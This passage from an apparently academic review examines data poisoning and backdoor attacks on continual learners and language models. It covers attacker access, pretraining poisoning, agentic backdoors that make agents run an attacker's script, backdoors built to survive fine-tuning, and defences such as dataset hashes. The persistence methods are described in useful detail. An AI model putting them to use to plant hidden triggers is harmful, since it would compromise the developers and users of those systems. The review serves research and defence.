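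Attackers may not need direct access to the dataset. Kluss and Bunzel suggest that someone could place manipulated objects where a self-driving system will photograph them and later learn from the pictures.

### Controlling the training process

A company that trains a model for someone else can read and change everything in the learner state, which is more access than BrainWash assumes. It may not need such an attack, because it can damage the model's performance on an old task by editing the parameters directly. Poisoned data would still be useful if the client reran the training to check the company's work.

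Shared code can give similar access to someone who never sees the model, as in Guo and colleagues' blind backdoor.

The publisher of a pre-trained model has full access until release and usually none afterwards. A malicious publisher can prepare a backdoor with complete knowledge of the parameters, but the backdoor then has to survive training that the publisher does not control or see.

### When does one attacker have both?

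The table summarises what each position would typically allow.

| Attacker's position | Can read the current parameters | Can alter the next task's data |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of expired domains or Wikipedia editor | Only if the developer publishes them | A small share |
| User of a model that learns from users | Usually not | Their own inputs |
| Labelling contractor or data supplier | Usually not | Up to a whole task |
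| Owner of a device that stores the model | Yes, with effort | Usually not |
| Publisher of a pre-trained model | Until the first update | Usually not |
| Participant in federated learning | Yes | Their own share |
| Insider or outside training company | Often | Often |

Only the parties in the last two rows regularly have both permissions. An outsider could also have both if a developer published every snapshot and kept training on web data.

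Even then, the attacker must be able to change the next task's data after training on the previous task ends, because BrainWash and PACOL compute their perturbations on the snapshot from that training. A supplier who had already delivered the data would see the snapshot too late to use it. The attacker therefore needs continuing write access to the stored data. Kluss and Bunzel describe a malicious employee or database intruder who might have this access, but they do not estimate how common such attackers are.

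An attacker can often succeed without having all of these permissions. The black-box version of PACOL and the blurring attack by Pawlak and colleagues both did harm without read access to the victim's parameters. Write access to a large enough share of the data seems to matter more for causing forgetting than exact knowledge of the parameters.

### Language models learn in stages

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large collection of text, then train it further on example answers, on human preferences between answers, and often on tasks with checkable results. Each stage starts from the parameters of the previous one, as in continual learning, but there are only a few stages, and they differ in their training objectives as well as their data. The attacks also differ in timing, since most attacks on image classifiers poison a late task to damage an earlier one, while the main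 studies of language models plant a backdoor early and test whether it survives clean training.

Souly and colleagues studied how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor during pretraining. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

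The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered more than their share. The linear classifier with a trigger input may explain this, because clean examples don't change the trigger's weight, no matter how many are added. The finding may not apply to attacks that cause forgetting. PACOL's poisoned images have no trigger, and clean images of the same task update the same parameters, so adding more clean data should weaken the attack.

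Planting a backdoor is also easier than making it last. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Training the model on German questions with English answers then almost removed it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what that behaviour is might not include anything similar.

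Clean training can also make a model harder to poison later. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning, the attack needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000.

### A backdoor that survived clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found much greater persistence. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The attacker could add documents to the pretraining text but knew nothing about the model or its later training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script.

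One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request. With the largest model, this backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of test prompts after training on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command.

In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. If the attempts were independent, an agent that produced the command in 8% of them would score about 93%. An 8% rate would still be dangerous for an agent in regular use, but these percentages aren't comparable with the success rates for image backdoors, where each image usually gets one attempt.

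The backdoor was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, succeeding on 10.5% of prompts after all the training. However, the two tests also placed the trigger differently. The file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task.

The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. The successful ones stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. Documents that showed an assistant responding to the trigger file path with the command succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires.

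This may partly explain why Souly and colleagues' backdoors faded, since their poison also demonstrated the behaviour instead of describing it. But Hu and colleagues' training after the poisoning did not directly oppose the planted behaviour. They also used far more poison, about 500,000 documents at a rate of 0.1%, compared with 250 in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare string, the final success rate was 1.4% in a single run.

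Success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest with the file path. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model is far smaller.

### Sequential fine-tuning

The closest parallel to a continual learner is a language model that users fine-tune on one task after another. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who publishes such a model with a backdoor and has no control over it afterwards. The backdoor makes the model refuse to answer when a trigger appears in a prompt to classify text as positive or negative. The user first fine-tunes the model on clean examples of this task and then on programming and mathematics.

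The P-Trojan attack uses white-box access before release to choose the trigger. It relies on the same one-step approximation as BrainWash, but in reverse. The attacker looks for a trigger that makes the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor point in similar directions, so that clean training also strengthens the backdoor by lowering its loss. To save computation, P-Trojan compares the gradients at the output of the model's last layer instead of across all parameters.

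The table gives success rates for two models. BadNet uses a fixed trigger of rare tokens. BadNet-CE optimises the trigger for immediate success, and BadEdit changes the parameters directly.

| Success rate (%) | At release | After clean training on the same task | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
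| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadNet | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

BadNet, BadNet-CE and P-Trojan used the same proportion of poison, trigger length and number of training steps. Comparing them comes close to a test the image experiments lacked, one that varies whether the attacker can read the parameters while keeping the ability to change them fixed. The backdoor lasted when the attacker read the parameters and used them to plan for later training, but otherwise it faded.

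Gradient alignment may not be the whole explanation. In the smallest model, the cosine similarity with the clean task's gradients was 0.20 for BadNet and 0.60 for P-Trojan. Both figures are positive, although Cui and colleagues describe the lower one as a conflict. By the approximation above, clean training should therefore have strengthened BadNet too, but its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The gradients may have changed during training, or their similarity at the last layer may be a poor guide to similarity across the whole model.

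Cui and colleagues also tested whether methods that protect against forgetting preserve backdoors. During the programming and mathematics stage, P-Trojan's success rate with the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67% under ordinary training, but stayed at 100% when the user replayed clean examples of the original task or froze part of the model. With the smallest model, however, BadNet-CE's success rate fell from 91% to 15% during this stage despite replay. Replay may therefore mainly preserve backdoors that depend on the same features as the clean task.

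A backdoor may also have to survive reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that write software, refining an existing backdoor so that its gradients are more compatible with later training. It also describes an earlier result from Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors for inserting vulnerable code survived safety training by reinforcement learning.

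None of these experiments tested whether poisoned data can make a language model forget an earlier task, so they do not show that BrainWash or PACOL would work on one. Agents may also keep memories between sessions, so their behaviour can change while their parameters stay the same. An attacker who read the parameters of such an agent would see only part of its state.

### The value of worst-case assumptions

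Attackers with more access than most real attackers are still worth studying, because secrecy is a weak defence. A developer cannot take back a leaked copy of a model and may not know that one exists. Testing only weaker attackers can also mislead. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, testing only BadNet would have led to the conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning removes most backdoors.

Researchers who assume access may also overlook easy ways to prevent it. Hundreds of papers begin with an attacker who can already modify the training data, according to Carlini and colleagues. They instead asked how the attacker would do so, and found defences that leave the learning algorithm unchanged. A dataset's maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image so that users can discard any that have changed, and the maintainers of six of the datasets now do this. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot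 for a day and apply trusted corrections before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors revert 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

These defences have drawbacks too. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatches came from harmless changes such as resizing. Hashes also cannot help if an image was already malicious when the maintainers first collected it. Still, a day's delay harms a continual learner less than a stiffer penalty that slows its learning on every clean task.

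Worst-case analysis also depends on who moves last. In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses the input after the defender has fixed the model. Souly and colleagues note that poisoning reverses this order, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned data before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. With a continual learner, the two sides take turns, since the operator can inspect each task before training on it, and an attacker who can read the resulting snapshot can adapt the next task. In Hu and Duan's game, the attacker can respond to the defender's choice at every task. This assumption is cautious for an operator who trains on data immediately, but it may be too pessimistic for one who holds the data back and checks it first.
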